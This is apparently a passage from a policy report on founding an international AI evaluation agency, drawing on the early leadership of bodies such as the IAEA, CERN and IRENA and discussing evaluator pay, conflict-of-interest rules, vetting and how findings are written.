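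The two headships are also a poor test of leadership style. Thomas could appeal to the trade unions and employers with seats in the ILO's organs when governments resisted, whereas Drummond had only governments to persuade. The surviving evidence also favours Thomas. His staff wrote admiring memoirs, while League officials destroyed most of Drummond's papers in 1940 for fear of a German invasion. Early historians thought Drummond passive. His biographer James Barros later found that he was an active diplomat behind the scenes, but that most of his political initiatives achieved little. The head of an AI agency would need some of each man's methods, since the job would involve winning access to laboratories in private and warning the members in public.

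### Cole, Eklund and the growth of nuclear safeguards

The IAEA opened in 1957 under Sterling Cole, an American congressman who had chaired Congress's committee on atomic energy, according to the IAEA's *In Memoriam*. The agency's founders had expected it to supply nuclear fuel and inspect how buyers used it. But countries found it easier to buy directly from the United States, and the agency's first sale, to Japan in 1959, was only three tonnes of uranium.

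Being American did not help Cole much. In 1958 he protested to President Eisenhower about an American agreement with Euratom, the European atomic energy community, under which Euratom would inspect its own members' plants instead of admitting the IAEA, but the United States went ahead. The Board of Governors approved the IAEA's first safeguards rules in January 1961, during Cole's term, but they covered only small reactors.

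Sigvard Eklund, a Swedish physicist who had helped to build his country's first reactor, took over in December 1961 and stayed for 20 years. During that time safeguards grew from a minor activity into the work for which the IAEA is best known. In *Sigvard Arne Eklund*, ICTP, the physics centre in Trieste that the IAEA helped to found, quotes a president of the UN General Assembly on his "firm hand and wise guidance". By contrast, Heise's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* attributes the growth of safeguards to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty (NPT).

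The dates support neither explanation completely. The board extended the rules to large reactors in 1964, adopted a broader system in 1965, and added reprocessing and fuel plants in 1966 and 1968. States opened the NPT for signature in July 1968, so it cannot have caused these steps, although states were already negotiating it by the time of the later steps. Eklund was in office throughout, but a change in Soviet policy seems more important. Until about 1963 the Soviet Union resisted safeguards as an American project. After the Cuban missile crisis it began to support them, partly because it wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from West Germany. It had opposed Eklund's appointment in 1961, so early confidence in him can hardly explain the change.

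The NPT explains the scale of the IAEA's inspections. Before it, the agency could inspect only what it had supplied or what states chose to submit. Under the treaty, every member without nuclear weapons had to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. Eklund's secretariat then helped governments negotiate a model agreement, which they completed in 1971. West Germany and Japan insisted on limits to inspectors' access, and their habit of concentrating on declared sites came more from those limits than from any preference of Eklund's.

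Eklund's most plausible contribution was having a working inspectorate ready when the treaty's negotiators needed one. They could have created a new organisation, and might have if the IAEA's technical work had been poor. That is hard to test, because Eklund led the agency throughout the period. On this evidence, the treaty deserves most of the credit for the inspectors' powers, but Eklund deserves some for the IAEA receiving them.

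### Amaldi, Bloch and Bakker at CERN

CERN's most important early decisions came before it had a Director-General. The Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi ran the provisional organisation as Secretary-General from 1952 to 1954. In those two years the member states chose a site near Geneva, and small groups of physicists and engineers began to design the accelerators. In August 1952 some of them visited the Brookhaven laboratory in the United States and learned of a new way to focus particle beams. They dropped a lower-risk design and persuaded the provisional council to back a machine with about three times the energy, although nobody had yet shown that it would work.

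Felix Bloch, a Swiss-born Nobel laureate from Stanford University, became the first Director-General in October 1954. The council accepted his resignation on 24 February 1955, and he left that August. CERN credits Bloch with starting its research on cosmic rays, and records that his deputy, Amaldi, thought his human qualities suited him to the job. But Bloch disliked the job, and the *Physics Today* notice *Bakker succeeds Block as CERN head* quotes his complaint that the administrative duties were "unexpectedly heavy" and left too little time for research. Amaldi had also given up his post to return to physics in Rome, so CERN was losing its two most senior people during construction.

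The Dutch physicist Cornelis Bakker, who had led the design of the smaller accelerator since 1952, was deputy when he took over from Bloch in September 1955. The smaller accelerator started in August 1957 and the larger one in November 1959. Bakker ran CERN until he died in an air crash in April 1960. John Adams, who had led the team that built the larger machine, then became acting head, according to CERN's *List of Directors-General*.

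Bloch's departure did little visible damage, probably because the design teams did not depend on him. They had specific machines to build, budgets and leaders who stayed. CERN's habit of publishing its results came from the 1953 convention, which required it and ruled out military work, rather than from Bloch or Bakker. Bakker kept a good plan on course, which historians can easily overlook because it produced no dramatic decisions.

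An AI agency that appointed a famous researcher could lose that person for the same reason, so it should find out before the appointment whether the candidate expects to keep doing research. The agency would also cope less well than CERN with the loss, because its evaluators could not issue a disputed finding without a director to defend it.

### Pelosse and Amin at the renewable energy agency

The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) also changed heads early, but after an open quarrel. In June 2009 its preparatory commission chose Hélène Pelosse, an official from the French ecology minister's private office, as interim Director-General. She won what IRENA (2009) called a "close and fair election" among four candidates. At the same meeting the states chose Abu Dhabi as the headquarters. The United Arab Emirates had offered generous funding to win it, and became host and main donor.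 IRENA depended on voluntary contributions because its treaty was not yet in force.

Pelosse made a balanced staff an early priority and aimed for half of recruits to be women, according to World-Gen. She also arranged for a UN office that runs projects for other agencies to handle IRENA's personnel, finance and legal work, so IRENA could start before it had its own departments.

She resigned in October 2010, after about 16 months. In an interview with AFP (2010), she said she had faced "intimidation" and that the Emirates had forced her out. AE Africa's *UAE Reportedly Axes IRENA's Female Leader*, which relayed the interview, adds her claim that the host had delayed payments and complained about her to Paris, partly because she had worn a T-shirt advertising the target for women. Renewable Energy Magazine's *Renewing the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA)* described crisis and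 panic among people who had followed the agency from early on. IRENA's *Decision on the Resignation of the Interim Director-General* (2010) records that the commission thanked her and settled the terms of her departure in an agreement. These sources don't establish whether poor management or pressure from the host came first, and each could have made the other worse.

Her successor, Adnan Amin of Kenya, had worked for years in the UN system and directed the office that coordinates its agencies. IRENA had selected him as deputy that August so he could take over on 1 November (IISD, 2010). According to IRENA, he said his priority was to put the agency on "a firm institutional footing". A later IRENA report shows that this work was basic and covered staff and financial rules, a savings fund for employees, contracts and a housing agreement with the host. The members made Amin the first full Director-General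 in April 2011. He served until 2019, by which time IRENA had about 160 members.

Amin also had an easier start. The treaty had entered into force in July 2010, and members owed assessed contributions from 2011, so he depended less on the host's goodwill than Pelosse had. The falling price of solar power then made renewable energy more attractive to governments. His experience probably helped with the rules and contracts, but the agency's finances improved largely because of the treaty.

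Pelosse's case is the closest to what the first head of an AI agency might face. She had to build an office on voluntary contributions, in a city she had not chosen, whose government paid many of the bills. A head in that position cannot risk a quarrel with the host government, even over something as small as a T-shirt.

### Jin Liqun at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) opened in Beijing in January 2016. China had proposed the bank and supplied nearly a third of its capital. The United States had urged its allies to stay out, fearing that the bank would serve Chinese foreign policy and weaken lending standards, but Britain, Germany and France joined. China held about 26 per cent of the votes, enough to block major decisions that need 75 per cent, including the choice of president.

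The first president, Jin Liqun, was a former Chinese vice-minister of finance and a former vice-president of the Asian Development Bank. He had led the interim secretariat since 2014 and had largely set up the office he took over. He promised that the bank would be "lean, clean and green". At the end of its first year it had fewer than 100 staff, while the World Bank had more than 10,000. It recruited people of any nationality, including Americans.

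The members chose a non-resident board. Its 12 directors do not live in Beijing and meet several times a year, whereas the World Bank's directors work full time at its headquarters. A non-resident board is cheaper and finds it harder to interfere in daily management. It also finds it harder to supervise the president, which matters more when the president comes from the largest shareholder. From 2019 the board let Jin approve some projects himself, within limits it set.

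Jin answered the doubts about quality by drawing on the expertise and rules of older development banks. Former World Bank staff helped to write the AIIB's founding articles and its rules on environmental and social harm, which resemble those of the older banks. Six of the AIIB's first nine projects were joint ventures with such banks, and in these it could apply its partner's rules. This gave its small staff access to experienced project teams and reassured the European members. But the joint projects did not show what standards the AIIB would apply on its own, and campaigners complained that its own rules left too much to its managers' discretion.

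The evidence on whether China controls the AIIB is mixed. India became the bank's largest borrower and remained so after Indian and Chinese soldiers fought on their border in 2020. In 2022 the bank suspended its business in Russia and Belarus, although China did not join the sanctions against Russia. But in June 2023 its Canadian head of communications, Bob Pickard, resigned and said that members of the Chinese Communist Party dominated the bank from inside. Canada then froze its dealings with the bank. An internal review found no evidence for his claims, but it was unlikely to settle the matter because the bank was investigating itself.

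Jin left in January 2026 after two five-year terms, and Zou Jiayi, also a former Chinese vice-minister of finance, replaced him. It is too early to know how much of his practice will survive. The choice of another Chinese official suggests that governments believe the presidency belongs to China, just as they believe the IMF's top post belongs to Europe. Jin's caution may have reflected China's interests rather than his own principles, since a bank with weak standards would have had trouble borrowing cheaply and keeping its European members.

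China's new AI organisation in Shanghai could use similar methods to win over sceptical governments. Borrowed standards would help less with AI, because older bodies have no tested rules for frontier models.

### Which patterns recur

| Case | Inherited | Early decisions | What lasted | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| League and ILO | Vague powers; a Franco-British bargain over posts | International staff; Thomas's separate seat and campaigns | The ban on government instructions; the ILO's autonomy | Whitehall models; support from small states and unions |
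| IAEA | A fuel-supply role that few states used | First rules for small reactors under Cole; wider ones under Eklund | Safeguards as the main task | Soviet change of policy; the NPT |
| CERN | A site, design teams and a convention | Ambitious accelerator under Amaldi; continuity under Bakker | Leadership by scientists and engineers; open results | The convention; strong project teams |
| IRENA | Voluntary funds and a powerful host | Target for women and outside administration under Pelosse; basic rules under Amin | A functioning secretariat | Treaty in force; assessed dues |
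| AIIB | Chinese capital, votes and headquarters | Small staff; borrowed standards | Too early to judge | The members' choice of board; the need for cheap credit |

The first permanent head often did not have the largest lasting effect. The person who did was probably Amaldi or Bakker at CERN, Amin at IRENA and, if anyone, Eklund at the IAEA. Only Drummond, Thomas and perhaps Jin fit the usual picture of a founder. This weakens the claim that the first head matters most, but an organisation's early years may still matter, whoever is in charge.

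Avenol, Lester, Butler, Bakker and Amin were all deputies before they became heads. CERN and IRENA avoided a vacancy when their heads resigned because they had deputies in place. The risk is that governments may choose a future head when they choose a deputy. Britain and France in effect did this when they shared out the League's deputy posts, since Avenol became its second head. Governments that pick the deputies of an AI agency should ask whether they would accept each one as its head.

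Other lessons each rest on a single case. The League is the only one of the five where staff resisted a head who had turned against the organisation's purpose, and the ILO is the only one where a head built support among unions and employers. Only the AIIB has a non-resident board, and it has not yet had a scandal large enough to test whether such a board would notice one. These episodes show what can happen, but they are too few to estimate how often it would.

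A successor could change working habits quickly but formal rules only with difficulty. Avenol ended regular meetings of the directors within about two years, without needing a vote. He could also dismiss people if he could present the dismissals as savings. But he never fully replaced the old way of distributing work, and he could not repeal the staff regulations by himself. At IRENA, Amin could set the basic rules within months because his predecessor had settled so few. If the first head of an AI agency lets evaluators publish dissenting notes, that practice will be safer in the staff regulations than in a memo that the next head can withdraw.

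## Recruiting and keeping the staff

Besides good staff regulations, the agency needs people who can test frontier models, and such people are rare. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, pointed out in July 2026 that no multilateral body has technical staff who could examine an AI laboratory's work. The agency would need to hire people from AI companies and national institutes, but the usual international pay scales suit them less well than administrators.

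### Independence, competence and geography

Article 100 of the United Nations Charter bars staff from taking instructions from any government or "any other authority external to the Organization". Governments promise in return not to try to influence the staff. In an AI agency, the ban on instructions from other authorities would matter as much as the ban on instructions from governments, because it would cover an evaluator's former employer, which may want to rehire the evaluator.

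Under the UN's standards of conduct, as set out in the 2025 report of the International Civil Service Commission (ICSC), staff do not represent governments, even when they are on loan from one. They may not take sides publicly on controversial matters, including on social media, and must use internal channels to disagree with the head of their organization. These limits on speech could put off AI researchers, many of whom argue in public about how dangerous the technology is. The agency could let its staff publish their methods and research while keeping them out of arguments about particular companies or laws.

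Article 101 of the UN Charter makes "efficiency, competence, and integrity" the paramount consideration in hiring, but also requires "due regard" to recruiting from as many regions as possible. Governments count their nationals and complain when there are too few, so the UN Secretariat gives each member a target range for certain professional posts. Its formula distributes 40 per cent of the posts equally among members, 55 per cent according to their dues and 5 per cent by population. If an agency with the UN's membership and dues had 150 evaluators, the midpoints of the ranges would be about 19 posts for the United States, 18 for China and a third of a post for a very small state.

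Many qualified candidates live near San Francisco or London, although their nationalities are more varied. The agency could give every applicant the same practical test, such as finding a fault that examiners have planted in an evaluation, and consider geography only among those who pass. Paid fellowships could train people from countries that have no evaluators. Reserving posts for governments' nominees would be a mistake, because those governments would soon treat the posts as their own, as the great powers did at the League of Nations.

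### UN pay and AI pay

International pay follows the Noblemaire principle, under which an organisation that recruits from every country must pay enough to attract people from the country with the best-paid civil service. For the UN, that country is the United States. According to the ICSC (2026), UN professionals should take home 10 to 20 per cent more than their American federal counterparts after allowing for living costs, and the difference is now 17 per cent.

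The principle compares UN pay only with that of national civil services. In 2025 the ICSC kept the United States as its benchmark because Austria and France, the most likely alternatives, were more than 25 per cent behind on cash pay. It also found that the OECD paid 26.0 per cent more than the UN for similar work, and the World Bank 30.2 per cent more. Neither the comparison with civil services nor the one with international organisations includes a technology company.

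A UN professional's take-home pay is a net base salary plus a percentage of it for the cost of living in their city. The ICSC's *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories* for 2026 starts the base at $86,027 for grade P-4, which usually requires about seven years' experience. The percentages come from two notices by the ICSC's cost-of-living division. *Impact of the review of the Post Adjustment of New York* (Pagan, 2026) lists 56.3 for Austria and 79.7 for San Francisco from February, and *Post adjustment classification memo for May 2026* (Pagan, 2026) lists 79.6 for Britain. A new P-4 in Vienna therefore takes home $86,027 × 1.563, or about $134,500.

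| Job | City and date | Pay before tax | Approximate take-home pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN, P-4, first step | Vienna, February 2026 | – | $134,500 |
| UN, P-4, first step | London, May 2026 | – | $154,500 |
| UN, P-4, first step | San Francisco, February 2026 | – | $154,600 |
| UK AI Security Institute, top advertised technical package | London, 2025 | £145,000 | £89,000 ($120,000) |
| Research engineer at a frontier company | San Francisco, 2025 | $400,000 plus shares | $240,000 plus shares |

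The last two take-home figures are estimates for a single person, before pension contributions, converted at $1.35 to the pound. The company salary is a typical figure. OpenAI and Anthropic advertised base salaries of roughly $300,000 to $450,000 for such jobs in 2025.

The British institute has recruited a strong technical team even though it pays less than the UN. Even a new P-3 at the UN would take home about $128,000 in London. In San Francisco, a company's base salary is worth about one and a half times UN pay, a gap that some people would accept for interesting public work. Company shares are much harder to match. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee.

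The gap will probably widen. In July 2026 the ICSC proposed holding UN take-home pay in New York at its current level until the end of 2028 while it studies whether to lower the premium over the American benchmark. The staff federation FICSA opposes a lower premium in *UN Pay and Benefits Review Reaches Next Stage*. A programme inside the UN would have to follow the outcome, but an independent treaty body could set its own scale, as the OECD and the World Bank do. It could also copy the British institute, which pays an ordinary civil-service salary plus a technical allowance that makes up more than half of its top package.

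### A budget for 150 evaluators

A technical core of 150 people would be large enough to test several models at once. The lower budget uses the UN pay scale for Vienna, with 60 people at P-3, 60 at P-4 and 30 at P-5, all at the fifth step of their grade. Their take-home pay averages $142,000. The higher budget provides an average of $240,000, which matches the company salary in the table above but does not make up for the company shares. The other unit costs are assumptions.

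| Yearly cost | Assumption | UN pay | Company salary without shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay | 150 people | $21.3m | $36.0m |
| Pensions, insurance, families and moving | 40% of take-home pay | $8.5m | $14.4m |
| Computing | $200,000 per person | $30.0m | $30.0m |
| Secure offices, equipment and travel | $60,000 per person | $9.0m | $9.0m |
| Total | | $68.8m | $89.4m |
| Total in euros | $1.15 to the euro | €60m | €78m |

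*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets aside €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026, of which €150.1 million is for carrying out safeguards. The technical core would cost 35 per cent of the verification budget at UN pay and 45 per cent at the higher level. It would also do much less travelling than the IAEA, which carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 locations, in 2024.

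The higher salaries would add about €18 million a year, or 4.5 per cent of a €400 million budget. The founders could afford this but might find it hard to defend. The average evaluator would take home far more than the agency's lawyers and nearly as much as a UN assistant secretary-general, who would get about $248,500 in Vienna. The diplomats who approve the budget would probably be voting for salaries well above their own.

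The table leaves out managers, lawyers and support staff, so the full agency would cost more. Small bodies can be expensive per person. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) proposes a research institute with about 14 resident scholars and a budget of $12 million, or $857,000 per scholar, although it would not need access to any company's models. Computing is the least certain item in the table, and if its price fell, the savings could pay for the higher salaries. The IAEA has less room to adjust because staff take up 74 per cent of its operational budget.

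### Permanent posts, fixed terms and loans

Permanent posts protect independence because an evaluator who expects to stay until retirement can displease a government without worrying about who will approve the next contract. But the agency could be left with specialists in methods that no longer work, and dismissing them would be slow and unpleasant. International posts are also less secure than they sound. During the ICSC's 2025 pay review, some participants said that UN organisations offered neither job security nor career progression, and the UN's 2026 budget abolishes 2,900 posts, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*.

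Fixed-term contracts make it easier to replace staff whose skills are outdated, but they give managers power over anyone who wants a renewal. They also encourage staff to spend their last year looking for other work, and the most likely employers are the companies they inspect.

Secondment, in which a government or institute lends an employee, is the quickest way to fill an agency. Under the most generous arrangement, the lender keeps paying the employee's salary, so the agency gets an expert for free. The UN standards clearly require lent staff to be as independent as everyone else, but these staff will still return to a boss who decides on their promotions.

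Free loans of staff also favour rich countries. In the 1990s governments lent the UN's peacekeeping department several hundred officers at no charge, and most came from countries that could afford to lend them. Poorer members objected that richer ones were buying influence, and in 1997 the General Assembly told the Secretary-General to phase out the arrangement.

Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, suggested a small secretariat of national representatives. Countries with the most developed institutes, probably Britain and the United States at the time, would hold permanent positions, and one to three other members would serve in rotation. This seems sensible for a network that helps institutes share methods, but in an agency that judges companies, it would give two governments a permanent place among the people who write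 the findings.

An AI agency could give most evaluators five-year contracts, renewable once if a staff panel that includes outside experts approves. It could keep permanent posts for work that depends on institutional memory, such as security and the archive of past tests. Staff on loan could hold up to a tenth of the technical posts, provided the agency pays their salaries and the lender has no say over their work. AI companies should not lend staff.

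### UNSCOM and UNMOVIC

Two UN bodies with different staffing rules inspected Iraq for the same weapons, which allows an unusually direct comparison. The Security Council created the first, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), in April 1991, after the Gulf War. Its job was to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme.

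UNSCOM needed weapons specialists within weeks, and the UN had none. Governments lent most of them and generally kept paying their salaries. Governments also supplied intelligence, and the United States provided a U-2 spy plane. With this help, the inspectors supervised the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons, and in 1995 they helped force Iraq to admit that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme.

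From about 1996 some inspectors also listened to Iraqi radio traffic to learn how officials were hiding material. UNSCOM's leaders had approved this, but they relied on foreign intelligence services to interpret the recordings. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had taken over much of the eavesdropping. They also reported that American agents had hidden equipment in the remote monitoring system to intercept Iraqi military communications, without telling UNSCOM's leaders. American officials said the listening had supported the inspections, and Richard Butler, UNSCOM's head, denied that his organisation had spied for any country.

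By then the UNSCOM inspectors had left, just before American and British air strikes in December 1998, and Iraq never let UNSCOM return. Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports made the accusation credible to governments that had dismissed it.

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The new inspectors had UN contracts, were paid from Iraqi oil revenue, and were subject to Articles 100 and 101 of the UN Charter. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, who had previously led the IAEA, used the three years before Iraq readmitted inspectors to train a roster of people he could call up. He accepted intelligence from governments but gave them none in return.

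Between November 2002 and March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in Iraq. It found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and supervised the destruction of about 70 of them. It found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons, but said that it could not yet rule them out. American-led search teams found no such stocks after the invasion either, so UNMOVIC had been right to be cautious despite pressure from Washington for a different answer.

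Contracts explain only part of the difference. UNSCOM faced more than seven years of organised concealment, while UNMOVIC worked for under four months, during which an army gathering on Iraq's border made Iraq more cooperative. UNMOVIC also inherited UNSCOM's archive. UN contracts could not prevent the war. Some former UNSCOM inspectors complained that the new rules excluded experienced people, and the rules did exclude several specialists whose governments would not release them permanently.

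The UNSCOM scandal involved equipment as well as employees. A person on a UN contract can also install a hidden device, and a borrowed computer can leak information without its user knowing. An AI agency should own the computers on which it tests models, check their software itself and log every file that leaves them. Otherwise, an American evaluator in a Shanghai laboratory or a Chinese evaluator in San Francisco would face the accusation of spying that Iraq made against UNSCOM, and the agency would have no records to rebut it.

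### Seven years and out

The IAEA's statute requires the agency to keep permanent staff to a minimum. Most of its professionals leave after about seven years, though the agency makes exceptions and gives some inspectors longer contracts. The chemical weapons organisation has a stricter seven-year limit. Such limits bring in people with recent experience and free posts for other nationalities. They also prevent a small group from running an organisation for decades.

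In a technical core of 150, a seven-year limit would force out about 21 people each year even if nobody resigned, and the average evaluator would have served three and a half years. If newcomers needed a year before they could lead a test, a seventh of the staff would be learning at any given time. Moving staff would be comparatively cheap. At the ICSC's average of $19,138 to ship a household, bringing in 21 people and sending 21 home would cost about $800,000 a year.

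The loss of knowledge does more harm, because inspectors learn which explanations a plant manager tends to give and how a site looked before it was rebuilt. The chemical weapons organisation lost many of its founding inspectors within a few years of each other and later had to make exceptions to keep or bring back experienced people, including for its work in Syria.

AI knowledge goes out of date quickly, which strengthens the case for limiting how long staff can serve. But a limit would probably affect the wrong people, because evaluators with offers from companies may leave after two or three years anyway, while administrators have fewer reasons to go. The agency would do better to focus on persuading good evaluators to stay for five years, and it should let a panel exempt up to 30 of them from any limit.

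### How national AI bodies found their staff

Britain's institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million and a chairman from outside government, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, who reported directly to the prime minister. When he arrived, the responsible department had only one frontier AI researcher. He recruited well-known scientists first because he expected others to follow them. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

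The UK AI Security Institute's technical staff grew from about 30 in the spring of 2024 to more than 100 in 2025. Its senior team has included Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as chief scientist, and Jade Leung, also formerly of OpenAI, as chief technology officer. The first director, Oliver Ilott, was a career civil servant, and Adam Beaumont, who had worked at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, took over as interim director in 2025. The institute thus changed directors within two years but kept much of its scientific leadership. Reliable figures on how many ordinary staff leave are harder to find than headcounts, and fast hiring is little evidence of how well the institute keeps people.

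The American institute, founded in November 2023 inside a federal standards agency, recruited respected researchers but could not protect their mission. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 after the change of president. That June the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the institute's name, calling it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and gave it new priorities, including opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Wallsten says that the government dismantled and repurposed the institute in less than two years. Accascina notes that the centre still tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with companies, so "dismantled" seems too strong.

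An international agency could offer more stability than a national one, because a single election cannot change its treaty. It might therefore attract people who no longer trust a national government to keep its promises.

The EU AI Office, which opened in 2024 inside the European Commission, had more than 125 staff in 2025, including technical specialists, lawyers, economists and policy officials. It hired many specialists as contract agents, whose basic pay started at around €50,000 a year and who can usually stay no longer than six years. Candidates generally had to be EU citizens, which excluded most people at the British and American institutes. The post of lead scientific adviser was still vacant in mid-2025, several months after applications had closed. Unlike the British and American institutes, the office can legally require companies to answer its questions, but it needs experts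 to judge the answers.

Britain's experience suggests that public bodies can hire quickly if they offer a technical allowance, access to unreleased models and colleagues researchers already respect. An international agency in Vienna or Geneva may not be able to do the same. Many of the British recruits already lived in or near London, and most did not have to persuade a partner to quit a job and move abroad.

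### Shares, old employers and new ones

The UN has few rules that fit these recruits. According to FICSA's *Resolution from the UNGA on the Common System*, the General Assembly recently asked the ICSC to add guidance on preventing conflicts of interest to the revised standards of conduct. An AI agency would need more specific rules before it starts interviewing candidates.

An evaluator who owns $2 million of shares in a developer should sell them, just as the head should. But most employees of an unlisted company can sell only when the company permits it. The agency could accept a signed instruction to sell at the next opportunity, and until then keep the evaluator away from all findings about that company and its main rivals. If the shares were not sold within a year, the evaluator would have to move to work that did not affect any developer. Tax on the gains is another obstacle. Some American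 federal officials who have to sell investments can postpone this tax, and the agency should ask members to offer its staff the same relief.

Ian Hogarth's appointment suggests that such conditions are workable. He had invested in AI companies and agreed to sell his personal holdings in the ones that built foundation models or safety tools for those models.

Former employees should also stay out of decisions about their old company for two years. They could still explain how its systems work, as long as someone else writes the finding. This rule could leave a team short of people if too many of its members came from the same company. If 20 of the 150 evaluators came from one developer, the other 130 could test its models. But if eight of those 20 were on a 12-person cyber team, only four members of that team could do so. The agency should therefore limit former employees of any one company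 to a third of each team.

Departures are harder to manage, because evaluators, like the agency's head, may go easy on a developer they hope to join. Staff should report job talks with a developer as soon as they begin and stop working on that developer the same day. Those who have written findings about the developer or handled its confidential results should then wait a year before joining it or a direct competitor, on full pay if they have no other work. If 20 people a year qualified for this pay, at the average UN salary in the budget, it would cost about $2.8 million.

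A long ban would be hard to enforce, particularly in California, where the law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor. The agency could pay former staff monthly during the waiting period and stop if they broke the agreement. It could also refuse to deal with any company representative still in the waiting period, which would make them less useful to a company that hired them early.

### Vetting and nationality

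The agency has to check evaluators' backgrounds because they might see model weights that a foreign intelligence service would pay a great deal for. It has no intelligence service to do the checks, and if it asked each candidate's government for clearance, that government could block people it disliked. The UN had this problem in the 1950s, when American investigators looked for communists among the UN's American staff. Secretary-General Trygve Lie dismissed several who had refused to answer questions, and a tribunal later awarded some of them compensation. From 1953 the United States ran a loyalty board for Americans seeking work in international organisations, which lasted until a court ruled against it in 1986.

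The agency should do its own checks on candidates' employment, debts and undisclosed foreign ties. Any government could submit evidence about a candidate, but a panel inside the agency would decide, and the candidate would hear the substance of the allegation. Some governments will not trust this vetting, but they may trust it more if no evaluator acting alone can copy model weights and if two people of different nationalities have to approve each access.

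Nationality is a harder question. IAEA safeguards agreements let states object to particular inspectors. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the most experienced ones, about a third of the core group working there, according to the IAEA's head. But there are sometimes good reasons to restrict access. When the IAEA examined nuclear weapon designs from Libya in 2004, it relied on people from countries that already had such weapons, to avoid spreading the knowledge.

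An AI agency could bar nationals of the developer's home country from signing a finding, and bar nationals of a declared rival from access to weights and the most dangerous test results. If China were the declared rival, an agency with 19 Americans and 18 Chinese among its 150 evaluators would have 113 people free of both restrictions for an American model. If it had hired 60 Americans because they were the easiest to find, it would have only 72. Geographical balance would therefore improve the agency's capacity as well as please its members. The restrictions should cover specific files, last for a fixed time and apply equally to every country, because a general ban on one country's nationals would give that country a good reason to leave.

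### Would anyone qualified still apply?

Companies and some researchers will object that these rules exclude the people the agency needs. Someone who knows how a frontier laboratory works usually owns shares in one, has friends at several and plans to return to the industry. If that person also has to move abroad, take a pay cut and wait a year before the next job, they may decline to join, and the agency may be left with scrupulous evaluators who do not understand the systems they test.

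The objection is right that each condition further reduces the number of candidates. As an invented example, suppose 600 people have the right skills and some interest in the work. If half would accept the pay, 60 per cent of those would sell their shares, and 80 per cent of the remainder would accept the waiting period, 144 candidates are left for 150 posts. Some of them might also refuse to move to Vienna. But if higher salaries persuaded three-quarters of the 600 to accept the pay, the same conflict rules would leave 216. Better pay might therefore solve the shortage without weaker rules, and would cost about €18 million a year, based on the earlier budget.

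The British institute hired more than 100 technical staff at lower pay than the UN offers, which is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the objection. But it could recruit from a large local pool of researchers, and an agency that opened elsewhere should expect to hire more slowly. A second testing office in London or another city with many researchers would help recruitment more than an exemption for shareholders.

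The agency can also vary the rules by job, and the strictest should cover people who handle unreleased models or sign findings. People who write general testing software or train national regulators could keep their shares after declaring them, and start their next job without a waiting period. A current company employee could spend a day explaining a system to the evaluators without joining the staff or seeing the evaluators' conclusions.

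If posts were still empty, the agency should test fewer models and publish which ones it had not tested. Managers under pressure to fill a team would be tempted to waive the rules on shareholdings for a brilliant candidate who owned shares in the company under inspection. The company's rivals could then easily challenge every favourable result the candidate signed.

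## How the agency would work from day to day

Even evaluators who own no shares in a developer can produce findings that nobody trusts if governments edit the text or the developer chooses what the evaluators see. The agency therefore needs procedures for writing findings, testing models, investigating incidents and handling disagreement among its own staff. Other organisations have used most of these procedures for years, so the procedures' weaknesses are well known.

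### Who controls the wording of a finding

The IPCC, the climate-science panel, gives governments the most control. Volunteer scientists write long chapters, which governments accept as a whole. Delegates then approve the short summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The scientists attend and can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters. A government finds it hard to dispute the summary afterwards because its own delegates agreed to it.

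The IPCC's process takes a long time, and government delegates can remove findings that are correct but awkward. Its sixth round of reports lasted more than seven years, from 2015 to 2023. At a meeting in Berlin in 2014, several governments objected to figures showing emissions by countries' income group. Delegates dropped the figures from the summary, although they stayed in the report's chapters. If an AI agency worked this way, the United States and China would both have to approve a statement that their models can attack electricity grids.

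The experts who write the International AI Safety Report have the final say over its text. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the more than 100 experts who contribute. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers, who can comment on the text but not veto it, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also comment on drafts. The second edition came out in February 2026, about a year after the first, with two short updates in between. But a government that never agreed to the text can easily ignore it, and a sceptical one can point out that the secretariat is based in Britain's AI Security Institute.

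The UN's scientific panel combines features of both. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General proposes 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. One co-chair comes from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

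More than 2,600 people were candidates for the UN's artificial intelligence panel, the Inquirer reported, and three UN bodies reviewed them. The General Assembly appointed the final 40 by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States voted against and called the panel a "significant overreach", though two Americans sit on it. Ukraine abstained because it believed the Russian nominee had close links to a state-owned bank. The Assembly's rules require panel members to disclose such conflicts of interest but do not specify which ones should disqualify a candidate.

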